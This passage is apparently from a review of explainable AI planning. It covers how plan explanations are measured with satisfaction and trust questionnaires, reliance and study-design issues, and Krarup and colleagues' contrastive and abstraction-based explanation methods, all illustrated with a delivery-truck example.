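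The conflict between completeness and brevity is sharpest when the plan is long. Bäckström and Jonsson (2014), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, asked whether long plans always have short descriptions. Even a small problem can have a very long plan. One of their examples is a binary counter, which is like a row of switches that must go through every combination in order. With five switches, it takes 16 actions to reach the combination in which only the last switch is on. Each extra switch doubles the number of actions, so with 30 switches it takes more than 500 million.

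That plan has a short description because the same patterns recur. But Bäckström and Jonsson prove that no method can describe every plan compactly, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long sequences of actions. They also conclude that it is unlikely that every solvable problem has at least one plan with a short description from which a computer can quickly read off the actions. This second result depends on assumptions in complexity theory that most researchers believe but nobody has proved.

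These results concern the worst case for recording every action in a plan. An explanation can leave actions out, so the plans experts usually see may still have short explanations. Bäckström and Jonsson think the outlook is better for explanation than for planning. They remark that an enormous plan is of little use to an engineer, and suggest grouping actions that serve the same purpose. In one of their examples, nearly the whole plan alternates between increasing a counter and checking a condition, and saying so explains the plan better than listing its actions.

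Seegebarth and colleagues use a similar method to shorten explanations. A plan may have hundreds of steps, and explaining a single step can involve dozens of links to others, so they let the proof refer to larger tasks such as "send the picture". They also warn that an explanation based only on such tasks may be too short to be informative.

Too much detail may also do harm. *Ex-Plan*, a paper about software agents that choose actions from explicit beliefs and goals, describes a study in which people in some scenarios preferred contrastive answers, which were much shorter than full explanations. In some cases, a full explanation left people less confident that the system was right than no explanation did. However, these agents were not planners, and lower confidence is a fault only if the system was right.

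One compromise is to give a short contrastive answer first and let the expert ask for more, but this takes time and helps only if she suspects there is more to ask.

Certainty may conflict with disclosing the model's limits. A proof can make an expert more confident in the whole plan, although it guarantees only that the plan follows from the model. A dispatcher who has just seen a proof may be less likely to ask about the bridge.

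### What a computer can check

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explainable AI, divides explanation into two stages. Software first produces information about how a system reached its decision, and a person then interprets that information. Technical tests can show whether it is faithful to the system's reasoning. For the second stage, researchers can apply general principles of cognition even without a model of the particular user.

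For a plan, a computer can check a proof, count the facts in an explanation and measure how long it took to compute. It can also run the planner again to confirm that the alternative takes 35 minutes. Krarup and colleagues (2026) add two measures for testing a proposed cause. They remove it from the problem and see what happens to both plans:

- *convergence* = 1 − (remaining difference in cost ÷ original difference)
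- *perturbation* = change in the cost of the planner's own plan ÷ its original cost

Without the spoilage limit, both trucks take 25 minutes. Convergence is 1 − 0/10 = 1 and perturbation is 0/25 = 0, the best possible values. If driving took no time, the difference would also disappear, but the planner's own plan would drop from 25 minutes to zero, so perturbation would be 1. A computer can therefore detect that "because driving takes time" is a poor explanation.

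Completeness and monotonicity are also computable, but only with a model of what the person believes. If that model is a guess, an explanation that the software marks as complete may be incomplete for the actual dispatcher. Length is easy to measure, but it only roughly indicates how easily she understands the explanation.

Other criteria can only be tested with people. Chakraborti and colleagues propose in their survey that an explanation should let the user verify that her alternative fails or is no better than the planner's plan. Only the user can show whether she can do that, whether the explanation told her anything new, and whether she had time to use it. Finding what the planner's model leaves out requires someone who knows the work.

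## How do studies measure explanation quality and trust?

When researchers test an explanation on people, they can measure several outcomes, any of which can occur without the others. Suppose the planner tells the dispatcher why the unrefrigerated truck has to visit the butcher first. She may like the explanation (satisfaction), be able to work out what a different spoilage limit would change (understanding), make better delivery plans (performance), or get better at choosing which proposals to accept (reliance).

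In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues proposed many of the measures now in use. They published a later version as *Measures for explainable AI* (2023). They hypothesize that good explanations satisfy users and give them a good *mental model*, or understanding of the system, which then leads to appropriate trust and better performance. If this always held, researchers would only need a short satisfaction questionnaire.

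| Measure | What people do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness checklist | Independent judges answer yes or no to statements about the explanation | Whether it helps the actual users |
| Satisfaction scale | Users rate the explanation | Whether they understood it |
| Test of understanding | Users predict the planner's choice or judge whether a plan is valid | Whether they use what they know |
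| Task performance | Users make or choose plans, and researchers score them | Why the result was good or bad |
| Trust questionnaire | Users rate the planner | Whether it deserves their trust |
| Accept or override | Users decide on each proposal | Their reasons |

### Checklists and satisfaction ratings

Hoffman and colleagues wrote the *explanation goodness checklist* for judges who did not build the system. Its seven yes-or-no items include whether the explanation is detailed enough and whether it shows how reliable the software is. The check takes little effort and can catch a thin explanation before any user sees it. But no item covers whether the explanation is true, and a judge can only guess what a particular user already knows.

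The *explanation satisfaction scale* has eight statements, which users rate from 1 to 5 after working with the system. They include "This explanation of how the [tool] works has sufficient detail" and one about whether the explanation lets the user judge when to trust the tool. Most of the statements are about how the tool works, which makes the scale a poor fit for planning. In the animation study by Krarup and colleagues, people most often asked why a plan contained an action. "The meat would spoil" answers such a question well but gives the dispatcher almost no information about how the planner works.

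Researchers therefore reword the scale's statements. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), for example, refers to "the trained model" in all eight statements. Adapting the scale to a planner would require a larger change, from "how the tool works" to "why it chose this plan", and the new scale might no longer measure the same thing.

The evidence for the original scale is also thin. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each draft statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction, and counted "essential" and "useful" together as agreement. On a scale from −1 to 1, average agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 across professional groups, against a recommended minimum of 0.50. Eight students and junior researchers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as a car's cruise control.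 They rated the good ones higher, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p < 0.08 rather than 0.05). The bad explanations were sparse and contained errors and irrelevant details, so even a clear result would not have shown that the scale can distinguish between two competent explanations.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) gives more reason for caution. In the study, 96 people rated an AI agent that had given them no explanations, "placebic" explanations with no useful information, or explanations they could act on. Satisfaction with the agent did not differ significantly between the three groups. With about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference, but the ratings gave no sign that people were more satisfied with explanations they could act on than with placebic ones.

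People also fail to rate different qualities of an explanation separately. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes a study in which 166 people compared two kinds of explanation for why software had marked a review as fake. Their ratings of satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, where 1 means that one rating perfectly predicts the other. The paper attributes this to a *halo effect*, in which a general impression influences every answer. A dispatcher who ticks "I understand" may therefore only be reporting that she liked the explanation.

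*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a review by Lopes and colleagues, who considered satisfaction ratings more informative when they come from experts, because lay people's satisfaction may not reflect the quality of an explanation. But an expert can still be satisfied with an explanation that leaves out a fact she doesn't know.

Another instrument, the *System Causability Scale*, has ten items, one of which concerns whether the explanation came in time. According to *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024), it suits systems that explain themselves over several exchanges. That is closer to how an expert explores plans. For the Italian version in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025) dropped one item because too few of their judges considered it essential.

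### Tests of understanding

A test avoids the halo effect because its answers are right or wrong. In a *prediction task*, researchers give people a new case and ask what the system will do. They might tell the dispatcher that the meat now keeps for 26 minutes and ask which route the planner would choose for the unrefrigerated truck. Someone who had only memorised "that truck goes to the butcher first" would get this wrong, because with a 26-minute limit the truck can visit the grocer first and finish in 25 minutes.

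Researchers can test a driver's understanding of the planner by asking her to predict its plans, and her understanding of the delivery problem by asking whether a given plan is valid. She might correctly predict that the planner will send the heavy truck over the bridge, and also know that the plan can't work. The prediction task alone would miss her knowledge that the plan can't work, which is more valuable than her ability to predict it.

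Another problem with yes-or-no questions is that people can get half of them right by guessing. Hoffman and colleagues recommend that people also state how confident they are in each prediction and explain it in their own words. They warn that people often overestimate how well they understand complex systems, but say that asking them to explain what they understand can correct this.

One test is rarely enough to measure an explanation's quality, because people who do well on one measure may not do well on another. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour any better. They also cite an experiment in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well with limited or even incorrect ideas about how it worked, which suggests that good performance does not always depend on understanding.

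### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire in research on people and AI dates from 2000, when Jian, Bisantz and Drury developed it for automation in general. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) lists all 12 statements, adapted to an automated decision aid. Five are negative, such as "I am wary of the automated decision aid", and seven are positive, such as "The automated decision aid is dependable". People usually rate each statement from 1 to 7.

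Hoffman and colleagues criticise several of these statements. The first four, about deception, underhandedness, suspicion and wariness, seem to them to measure the same thing. Another is that the system "has integrity", with no explanation of what that would mean for a machine. The last is about familiarity with the system, which researchers running an experiment already know about.

Scoring raises a bigger problem. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because the two correlated at about −0.95 in their data. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system worked properly and the other failed. The failing chatbot claimed that the sky is brown, and the failing car appeared not to slow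 for a pedestrian.

Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report trust and distrust as two separate scores, because the two correlated at only −0.70 and a single score fitted the answers badly. Two scores fitted much better, but still missed one of the three main thresholds they used for a good fit. They acknowledge that people may respond differently to negative wording, which would produce two scores even if trust and distrust were opposites.

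On the questionnaire, average trust in the chatbot was 4.57 when it answered correctly and 2.00 when it didn't. But a bad plan is rarely as obviously wrong as a brown sky, so this result doesn't show that the questionnaire would detect a planner's subtler mistakes.

Hoffman and colleagues assembled an eight-item *trust scale* from earlier questionnaires, including one about cruise control. They did not test it in the 2018 paper, but argued that it must be reliable and valid because its items resemble those of existing scales. Seven of the eight statements are favourable to the system, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will appear trusting. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) describes a version that reverses three of them to counter this. This reduces the bias but adds more of the negative wording that complicates Jian's scale.

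The item "I can count on it to be correct all the time" is especially awkward for measuring calibrated trust. If a planner sometimes makes mistakes, a well-informed user should disagree with the item, which lowers her trust score.

In the closest recent test with domain experts, *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed 66 people, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. The participants looked at still images of ships on a collision course and said what they would do. They then saw a simulated assistant's decision, with scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. Afterwards they completed 11 of the 12 items on Jian's trust scale and eight statements adapted from Hoffman and colleagues.

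The researchers checked both questionnaires with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items of a scale. Values above 0.8 count as good. Jian's items reached 0.91 and 0.94 in the two traffic scenarios, but the adapted statements reached only 0.63 and 0.61. Those statements covered understanding, distraction, usefulness and willingness to override, and the answers split into three factors, so a total score would have no clear meaning. The statement that the assistant was "very predictable" correlated negatively with others, although predictability counts towards trust on Hoffman's scale.

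The seafarers' answers also show why a single trust score can mislead, since people who don't distrust a system may not yet trust it much. The seafarers tended to disagree that the assistant was deceptive or suspicious, but were neutral on whether it was dependable and trustworthy.

A high alpha shows only that answers to a scale's items are consistent with each other, and small changes to the scale can lower it. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reworded Jian-style items to refer to the explanation instead of the system, and lost one item to a technical error. Alpha was 0.73 for trust and 0.68 for distrust. None of these checks involved people using an automated planner.

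Researchers usually hand out the questionnaire at the end, so it may miss a fall in trust after one bad plan if several good plans then restored it. Hoffman and colleagues recommend repeating at least some of the items during the task. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) also warns that questionnaires may miss changes from moment to moment, and combines them with measures of behaviour.

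### Performance and reliance

Performance measures record how well the person and the planner do together, for example how many deliveries arrive on time. The result needs a baseline, and Hoffman and colleagues suggest either current practice or the same system without explanations. The planner working alone is also a useful baseline, because a good planner can produce a good result even if its user contributes nothing.

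Suppose a planner proposes 100 plans, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad. One user accepts them all. Another judges each plan, accepting 70 of the good ones and rejecting 15 of the bad ones. A third can't tell which plans are bad and rejects 25 at random. The table gives the third user's average result.

| | Accepts everything | Judges each plan | Rejects at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plans accepted, of 80 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
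| Bad plans rejected, of 20 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 80 | 85 | 65 |
| Plans accepted, of 100 | 100 | 75 | 75 |

The user who judges each plan makes the most correct decisions, but she might well report less trust than the first user, who accepts everything, because she has seen the planner fail and can't agree that it is "correct all the time". Researchers who looked only at trust scores or the number of plans accepted would conclude that the first user had received the better explanation. They also couldn't distinguish the second user from the third by the number accepted. To measure calibration, researchers have to report decisions on good and bad plans separately.

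Even the total number of correct decisions can mislead, because it treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious. Compared with accepting everything, the second user rejects 15 bad plans but also 10 good ones. She does better overall unless rejecting a good plan does more than one and a half times as much harm as accepting a bad one. Accepting a bad plan may be far more harmful in aviation, while constant rejections could be the bigger problem in a warehouse.

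The result also depends on how good the planner is. If 95 of the 100 plans were good and she judged them as accurately as before, she would make about 87 correct decisions, compared with 95 if she accepted every plan. Her checking does better than accepting every plan only when fewer than about 86 plans in 100 are good. An explanation that helps people find errors in a weak planner's plans could therefore lower performance with a strong planner, unless they learn to reject fewer plans.

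People's reported trust in an AI doesn't always match how often they follow its recommendations. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 people with programming experience decided whether to accept changes to software. An AI system recommended accepting or rejecting each change, and gave either no explanation, a list of review comments, or the comments plus detailed notes within the code. Participants reported the most trust (3.99 out of 5) with the fullest explanations, but agreed with the AI most often (in 89% of cases) when they saw only the comments. Gao and colleagues suggest that the extra detail may have led people to question the recommendations more. We can't tell from the agreement rate whether that helped, because it depends on how often the AI was wrong when participants disagreed with it.

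To score reliance, researchers also need to know which plans are good, and they can't always get this from the planner. The heavy truck's route over the bridge is valid under the planner's model, so researchers who used that model as their answer key would mark the driver's override as a mistake. They need an independent standard, such as the judgments of experienced drivers who check the plans without seeing the planner's results.

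Researchers should observe overrides as well as ask about them. The seafarers rated the statement "If my own view differed, I would override the assistant", which records only an intention. Asking people for their own decision before they see the recommendation, as Jirak and colleagues did, lets researchers count how often people change their minds. A complete measure would also cover what people do after rejecting a plan, since rejecting a bad plan helps only if they can replace it with a better one.

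### Choices in designing a study

To show that an explanation made a difference, a study needs a comparison group that receives none. Jirak and colleagues wanted to know how explanations affect trust, but every participant saw the assistant's explanation before rating it, so that effect can't be determined from the ratings. A study can also include a group that receives placebic explanations, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. If these work as well as real ones, people are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

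The planner in a study should also make mistakes. The seafarers' assistant was always right, so accepting every recommendation would have been a perfect strategy. Such a study can't detect an explanation that makes people trust a bad plan. Choosing a realistic error rate is difficult. If a planner fails once in 100 cases, each participant has to judge about 1,000 plans to see ten bad ones. Raising the rate to one in five makes the study practical, but may make participants more suspicious than they would be at work.

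Deciding whether to assign preferences to participants involves a similar trade-off. If researchers assign them, for instance by giving ten points for each delivery and five for having the truck back at the depot, they can score every plan and compare groups. But assigned preferences are complete from the start, whereas the rover scientists Smith described discovered theirs by looking at plans. Researchers can observe that process if participants bring their own preferences, but then they have no common standard for scoring.

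Paying lay participants can give them a reason to care about assigned points. Eifler and colleagues, for example, paid bonuses in a study of conflicting goals. A bonus for good plans encourages effort, whereas participants paid a flat fee gain most by finishing quickly. Neither kind of payment gives participants the responsibility of someone who will have to defend the plan to colleagues. A bonus can also lead them to pursue points in ways that would make no sense in the job.

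Free-text answers need at least two people to sort them. "Why does the truck leave now?" could be a question about timing or about why the truck is leaving at all. If one researcher sorts every answer, the categories may reflect what that person hoped to find. Two raters who work separately, without knowing which explanation each participant saw, can measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

*kappa* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

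If two raters agree on 90% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Agreement of 90% would be much less impressive if nearly all the answers fell into one category, because the raters would then agree about that often by chance.

Sample size limits how small an effect a study can detect. If one explanation leads to 80% correct decisions and another to 85%, researchers need about 900 decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That means 90 people per group judging ten plans each, and more in practice, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

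Researchers need fewer participants if everyone tries every version, as in the code review study, because they can compare each person's results across versions. But participants learn as they go, so researchers have to vary the order, and someone who has seen an explanation can't forget it before judging plans without one.

### Why experts are scarce, and what replacing them costs

Experts are hard to recruit, which helps explain why researchers turn to lay participants. Ship's captains and rover operators are few, work shifts, and may need their employers to release them for a study. They also quickly notice an unrealistic task. Jirak and colleagues recruited through a maritime academy and its alumni for about four and a half months. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 finished it, and only about half of those were captains or officers of the watch. Scharowski and colleagues, by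 contrast, recruited 1,500 people through Prolific for £1.50 each.

Lay participants are adequate for some questions. If they can't follow an explanation of a plan with two trucks and a spoilage limit, a dispatcher may struggle with it too. Researchers can also give every lay participant the same information, so differences in experience don't affect the comparison.

Using lay participants has drawbacks when a study is about expert judgement. Lay participants, like those in the delivery study, can't object that the task description leaves something out. They are also learning the task while they learn the planner, and may value an explanation because it teaches them what any dispatcher already knows. An expert has routines, which may help her spot a bad plan or make her reject a good but unfamiliar one. She also works under time pressure and has to deal with the consequences of the plan.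 Simulators, which researchers have used with pilots, can recreate some of that pressure, but online questionnaires can't.

Lay participants may gain more from an explanation than experts because they start with less knowledge, or gain less because they can't combine the explanation with experience. Researchers therefore can't adjust results from lay participants by assuming that experts would do somewhat better.

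Students of the profession can partly substitute for domain experts, and the maritime survey included some. Researchers can also choose a task that the available participants already know. Gao and colleagues asked people with programming experience to review code, and these reviewers could object to a change for reasons the researchers had not supplied.

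## How can a planner show why its plan beats the expert's alternative?

When the dispatcher asks why the plan doesn't use the unrefrigerated truck, software can treat her question as a proposal and work out what would happen if the plan did use it. She can then see how much worse her alternative is or, if it is better, use it to improve the plan.

### From a question to a second plan

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup and colleagues turned this idea into a process with five steps:

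1. The user asks a question, such as "why the refrigerated truck and not the other one?"
2. The software turns the question into a constraint: the unrefrigerated truck must deliver the meat.
3. It adds the constraint to a copy of the planning model.
4. The planner solves the new problem.
5. The user compares the new plan with the original.

*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019), which describes an early version of the process, defines the comparison by which actions stay, which disappear, which are new, and how much the cost changes. In the delivery example, all the driving moves from one truck to the other, and the job takes 35 minutes instead of 25.

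Adding a constraint only rules plans out, so every plan that solves the new problem also solves the original one. The dispatcher can use the second plan unchanged if she prefers it.

Planners that work with times and quantities usually read models written in a language called PDDL2.1. The language has no direct way to require that a particular action appear in the plan, so Krarup and colleagues express such requirements by adding facts.

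| What the user wants | What changes in the model |
|---|---|
| Include an action | The action gets a new effect, the fact "done", and the goal now requires that fact. |
| Leave out an action | The fact "not done" is true at the start, and the goal requires it at the end. The action deletes it, and nothing restores it. |
| Allow an action only between two times | The action now requires the fact "allowed", which is true only between those times. |

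These changes work with any planner that reads the language, so an organisation can keep the planner it already uses.

Krarup and colleagues demonstrate the process in a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, put two pallets on shelves. The plan takes about 20 minutes. After setting up the last shelf, Tom drives on to another one for no obvious reason. When a user asks why, the software makes a new plan without that drive, which takes about 23.5 minutes. Without the drive, Tom blocks the shelf where Jerry was going to deliver a pallet, so Tom has to fetch that pallet instead.

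The extra time can also come from a pointless detour, as Fox and colleagues warned. Suppose the user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4. The planner has him go and set it up, then continues much as before. The plan takes three minutes longer, and the extra step achieves nothing. Krarup and colleagues tried a stricter constraint that required the step to contribute to a goal. The planner then made Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 and pick it up again, and the plan took 29 minutes.

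### When the alternative is better

Planning again takes time, and a constraint can make a problem harder to solve. To measure this, Krarup and colleagues added random constraints to 12 standard test problems, creating 840 new problems. The planner failed to solve 86 of these within the time limit, which was three minutes for all but one of the test problems. For each test problem, the median extra time needed to find a first plan was less than four seconds.

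On many of the harder problems, adding a random constraint led to a better plan than the original. The largest improvement reduced the plan cost from 256 to about 171. A constraint can help because it removes part of the search, which may lead the planner to a good plan it would not otherwise have reached in time. If random constraints can improve a plan, suggestions from someone who knows the work can too.

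Krarup and colleagues say the software should then acknowledge that the user's version appears better and explain what improved. "Better" here means better by the planner's own cost measure. If the two plans serve competing aims, such as speed and keeping a truck in reserve, neither is necessarily better overall.

### How users judged the comparison

Krarup and colleagues tested their software with 20 volunteers, mostly students, engineers, software developers and researchers, who imagined they worked in the warehouse. All of them could ask questions and see each new plan next to the original. For ten of them, the software also coloured the differences and highlighted the costs.

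The volunteers then rated the explanations on the satisfaction scale by Hoffman and colleagues. The median rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. People who saw the highlighting also asked more questions, 5.1 on average compared with 3.7, and spent about three minutes longer with the software.

This result supports highlighting the differences. It doesn't show that a second plan helps, because both groups received one. The result is also less certain than the reported p-value of about 0.0000001 makes it look, because that value fits a calculation that treats all 160 ratings as independent, although each person gave eight of them. The study also didn't test whether anyone understood the plan better.

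One volunteer who saw the highlighting still asked for "the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided".

### From a difference to its cause

The comparison shows the dispatcher that her truck takes ten minutes longer and goes to the butcher first, but she still has to work out why it can't go to the grocer first. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their display shows how the actions differ but leaves users to find the causes. Finding them is easy with two trucks but hard with 50, especially since the second plan may also differ from the first in ways unrelated to the question.

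*Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (Krarup et al., 2024) proposes a way to automatically find what causes one plan to be better than another. It uses *abstraction*, which means removing or loosening part of the planning problem so that every old solution still works. The software makes the same change to the original problem and the constrained one, then solves both again. If the two new plans are equally good, the part it removed or loosened was a cause of the difference.

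In the delivery example, removing the spoilage limit lets both trucks finish in 25 minutes, so the limit was a cause of the ten-minute difference.

A simplification is an abstraction only if plans that worked before still work. If the software removed the effect of loading a package, the package would never be in the truck, and some of those plans would fail. The resulting change in cost would then help little in explaining why the original plans differed. Similarly, if the software shortens a drive, it has to allow both the shorter time and the original one, or the old plans would no longer be valid.

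### Convergence and perturbation

Several abstractions may remove the same difference, so the software needs a way to choose between them. The two measures introduced earlier, convergence and perturbation, serve this purpose. Their formal definitions use these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Π | the original problem | two deliveries with either truck |
| c | the constraint from the user's question | use the unrefrigerated truck |
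| Πc | the original problem plus the constraint | two deliveries with the unrefrigerated truck |
| π and πc | the plans for Π and Πc | grocer first; butcher first |
| M(π) | the cost of plan π | 25 minutes |
| D(π, πc) | the size of the difference between the two costs | 10 minutes |
| α | an abstraction | remove the spoilage limit |
| πα and πcα | the plans for Π and Πc after the abstraction | grocer first in both |

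With these symbols, the two measures are:

convergence = 1 − D(πα, πcα) ÷ D(π, πc)

perturbation = D(π, πα) ÷ M(π)

Ideally, an abstraction removes the whole difference (convergence 1) without changing the cost of the original plan (perturbation 0). The table shows how five abstractions affect the two plans, which originally take 25 and 35 minutes.

| Abstraction | Planner's plan | Dispatcher's alternative | Convergence | Perturbation |
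|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the spoilage limit | 25 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Drop the cereal delivery | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Shorten the depot–butcher drive from 20 to 15 | 25 | 30 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shorten the grocer–butcher drive from 15 to 13 | 23 | 33 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Shorten the depot–grocer drive from 10 to 8 | 23 | 35 | −0.2 | 0.08 |

Without the cereals, either truck can drive straight to the butcher's in 20 minutes, so the difference disappears. But removing the cereals also removes half the job, which the perturbation of 0.2 reflects. "Because you also have to deliver cereals" is true, but it explains less about the choice of truck than the spoilage limit does.

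A faster road from the depot to the butcher's halves the difference between the two plans, so the length of that road explains only part of the difference. Both plans use the road between the grocer and the butcher, and shortening it saves two minutes in each, so its length explains none of the difference.

The last abstraction increases the difference from 10 minutes to 12, so convergence is negative. A slightly faster road to the grocer's helps only the refrigerated truck, because the meat would still spoil in the other one. This example contradicts Krarup and colleagues' statement that the remaining difference can't exceed the original one. Software that uses the measure should therefore allow for negative values.

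An impossible alternative has no cost to compare, so Krarup and colleagues set the original difference to M(π) + γ, where γ is a number larger than the cost of any realistic plan. This can undervalue a good explanation. Suppose the dispatcher asks why she can't use the heavy unrefrigerated truck, and the model includes the bridge's weight limit. Without that limit, the truck could do the job in 35 minutes. The limit therefore answers her question, but the truck's plan would still take ten minutes longer than the original, so convergence is slightly below 1 and the explanation counts as partial.

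The measures also don't show the dispatcher how much would have to change. Removing the spoilage limit altogether gives perfect scores, even though a cool box would be enough.

### How people explain the difference

In the 2026 study that contains the delivery example, Krarup and colleagues tested whether people explain plans this way. They gave 20 lay participants four puzzles, which involved the delivery, a satellite taking pictures, a builder choosing between a cart and a train, and a rover collecting rock and soil data. For each puzzle, participants saw the best plan and answered two questions about why an added constraint made it worse or left no plan at all. They wrote 160 explanations, each between seven and 88 words long.

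Two people independently sorted the explanations into causal ones, which gave a reason for the difference, and descriptive ones, which only stated it. For the satellite, "two instruments are being used" was descriptive, but adding that one instrument could take only one of the two kinds of picture made it causal. Of the 160 explanations, 123 were causal. The raters agreed on 89% of all the explanations, with a kappa of 0.63.

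The raters also translated the reasons into abstractions. For example, if someone wrote that the meat would spoil, the raters removed the spoilage limit from the planning model and calculated convergence and perturbation.

| Finding | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations that matched at least one abstraction | 151 of 160 | 94% |
| Abstractions that removed the whole difference | 159 of 265 | 60% |
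| Of those, abstractions that left the cost of the original plan unchanged | 127 of 159 | 79.9% |
| Explanations with exactly one abstraction, among those with any | 71 of 151 | 47% |

The paper's full list of abstractions doesn't quite match the third result. It includes 144 abstractions, about 91% of the total, that left the original plan's cost unchanged. The list and the third result both support the conclusion that when people found a complete explanation, it usually didn't change that cost.

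Slightly more than half of the explanations with any abstraction contained two or more causes, although Krarup and colleagues had expected most people to give only one. These causes could be parts of a single argument. For example, one participant wrote that the meat would spoil in the unrefrigerated truck, so the truck had to visit the butcher first, which made the journey longer. Someone who didn't know the problem would need the refrigeration, the spoilage limit and the driving time to follow this argument.

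The finding that 94% of explanations matched an abstraction shows that abstractions can represent what people write, but not that people reach their explanations by imagining a simpler problem. Almost any reason that mentions a feature of the problem can become an abstraction if a researcher removes that feature. The raters found abstractions even in descriptive answers.

The evidence that people look beyond the two plans is better. Krarup and colleagues estimated that about 81% of the identified content in the explanations came from other sources, such as the problem description or the participant's own reasoning. In three of the eight questions, the alternative was impossible, so participants had no second plan to look at, but their explanations were much the same. A display that only compares plans therefore leaves out much of what people use to explain them.

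The scores also depend on how the raters translated a phrase. Sixteen participants mentioned the longer driving time when explaining why the unrefrigerated truck was slower, and the study counted this as a complete explanation that left the original cost unchanged. In the simplified example, that is right if the phrase is translated as cutting the drive from the depot to the butcher's from 20 minutes to 10. If the drive is cut to 15 minutes, the phrase explains only half the difference. If it is cut to zero, both plans take 10 minutes and perturbation rises to 0.6.

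Sixteen of the 20 participants also gave the heavy truck's weight as a reason it couldn't do the job. The study classed this as partial because, as in the calculation above, the truck would still have been slower than the refrigerated one. Participants were explaining why there was no plan, but the measure required a plan that was just as good.

Some explanations were wrong. In the satellite puzzle, many people blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, but the satellite could do this during other work, so it didn't delay the plan. Altogether, 48 of the 265 abstractions had no effect on the difference. Software should therefore check that human explanations are true before copying them.

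The study has further limits as a guide to designing explanations for experts. None of the participants did the work in question, and each puzzle was small enough to understand from a short description and a picture. Participants answered the researchers' questions rather than asking their own. Most importantly, nobody read their explanations to make a decision. The study shows what people say when asked to explain a plan, which may differ from what would help a dispatcher decide whether to accept one.

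### Searching for a cause automatically

*Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, the companion paper from 2026, uses the study's findings to speed up the search for explanations. The test problems in that paper offer between 22 and 66 possible abstractions each. Software may have to combine several of them, and for every combination it has to solve two planning problems. Krarup and colleagues reduce the work with four rules:

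- **Ignore the order.** Removing the spoilage limit and then shortening a drive has the same result as doing it the other way round, so the software tests each combination only once.
- **Stop when the alternative has caught up.** An abstraction can never make the best plan worse. The software therefore adds further abstractions only while the alternative still costs more than the original plan did.
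- **Don't add to a complete explanation.** If removing the spoilage limit is enough, the software doesn't test that change together with others.
- **Don't add new actions to the original plan.** The software prefers changes that leave the plan alone or only take actions out of it, such as skipping a safety check before departure. Dropping the cereals breaks this rule, because the truck would take a road that wasn't in the plan.

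The second and third rules rely on the finding that complete explanations usually leave the original cost unchanged. The paper also says people tend to use few abstractions, although the study found no significant preference for a single one. This matters for the third rule because a person may need to hear "the meat would spoil" and "the truck isn't refrigerated" together, while the search would offer them as separate explanations, since removing either cause is enough.

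Krarup and colleagues then compared an unguided search with three ways of deciding which abstraction to try next. They tested them on 42 problems from four standard domains, using two planners. The table gives average times in seconds. A "complete" explanation removes the whole difference, and an "ideal" one also leaves the original cost unchanged.

| What the search tries first | First complete explanation | First ideal explanation | Complete explanations found per problem |
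|---|---|---|---|
| Small combinations, without guidance | 323 | 429 | 6 |
| The smallest remaining difference in cost | 232 | 339 | 8 |
| The smallest change in the original plan's cost | 252 | 356 | 8 |
| The fewest changes to the original plan's actions | 218 | 327 | 6 |

Looking at the actions in the original plan was fastest, and reduced the time to a first complete explanation by about a third. It may work well because two plans can have the same cost and still be very different, which comparing costs alone would not show. Looking at the remaining difference in cost took slightly longer but found more explanations.

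The unguided search already used the four rules, so these results measure only what the guidance added, not how much time the rules saved or whether they led to better explanations. The constraints were random and often made a problem unsolvable in ways that took several abstractions to repair, so real questions from experts might be easier to answer.

Even the fastest method took more than three and a half minutes on average to find a complete explanation, and almost five and a half to find an ideal one. Most of that time went into repeatedly solving planning problems, so better guidance can save only a limited amount of it. An engineer planning tomorrow's storage might wait that long, but a dispatcher with a driver waiting probably wouldn't. If the planner finds the second plan quickly, she could look at that first and read the cause when it arrives.

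Krarup and colleagues call the resulting explanations "human-aligned" because they resemble the ones people write. They note that people may still not find them satisfactory, and leave user tests to future work.

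## How can a planner explain that goals conflict, and does that lead to better plans?

A second plan shows the dispatcher the consequences of one alternative. It is less useful when she wants more than any plan can achieve, such as both deliveries and the truck back at the depot by minute 40. The planner could drop the cereal delivery and show her a plan for the other two goals, but she wouldn't know whether that delivery had to be dropped or the planner just happened to leave it out.

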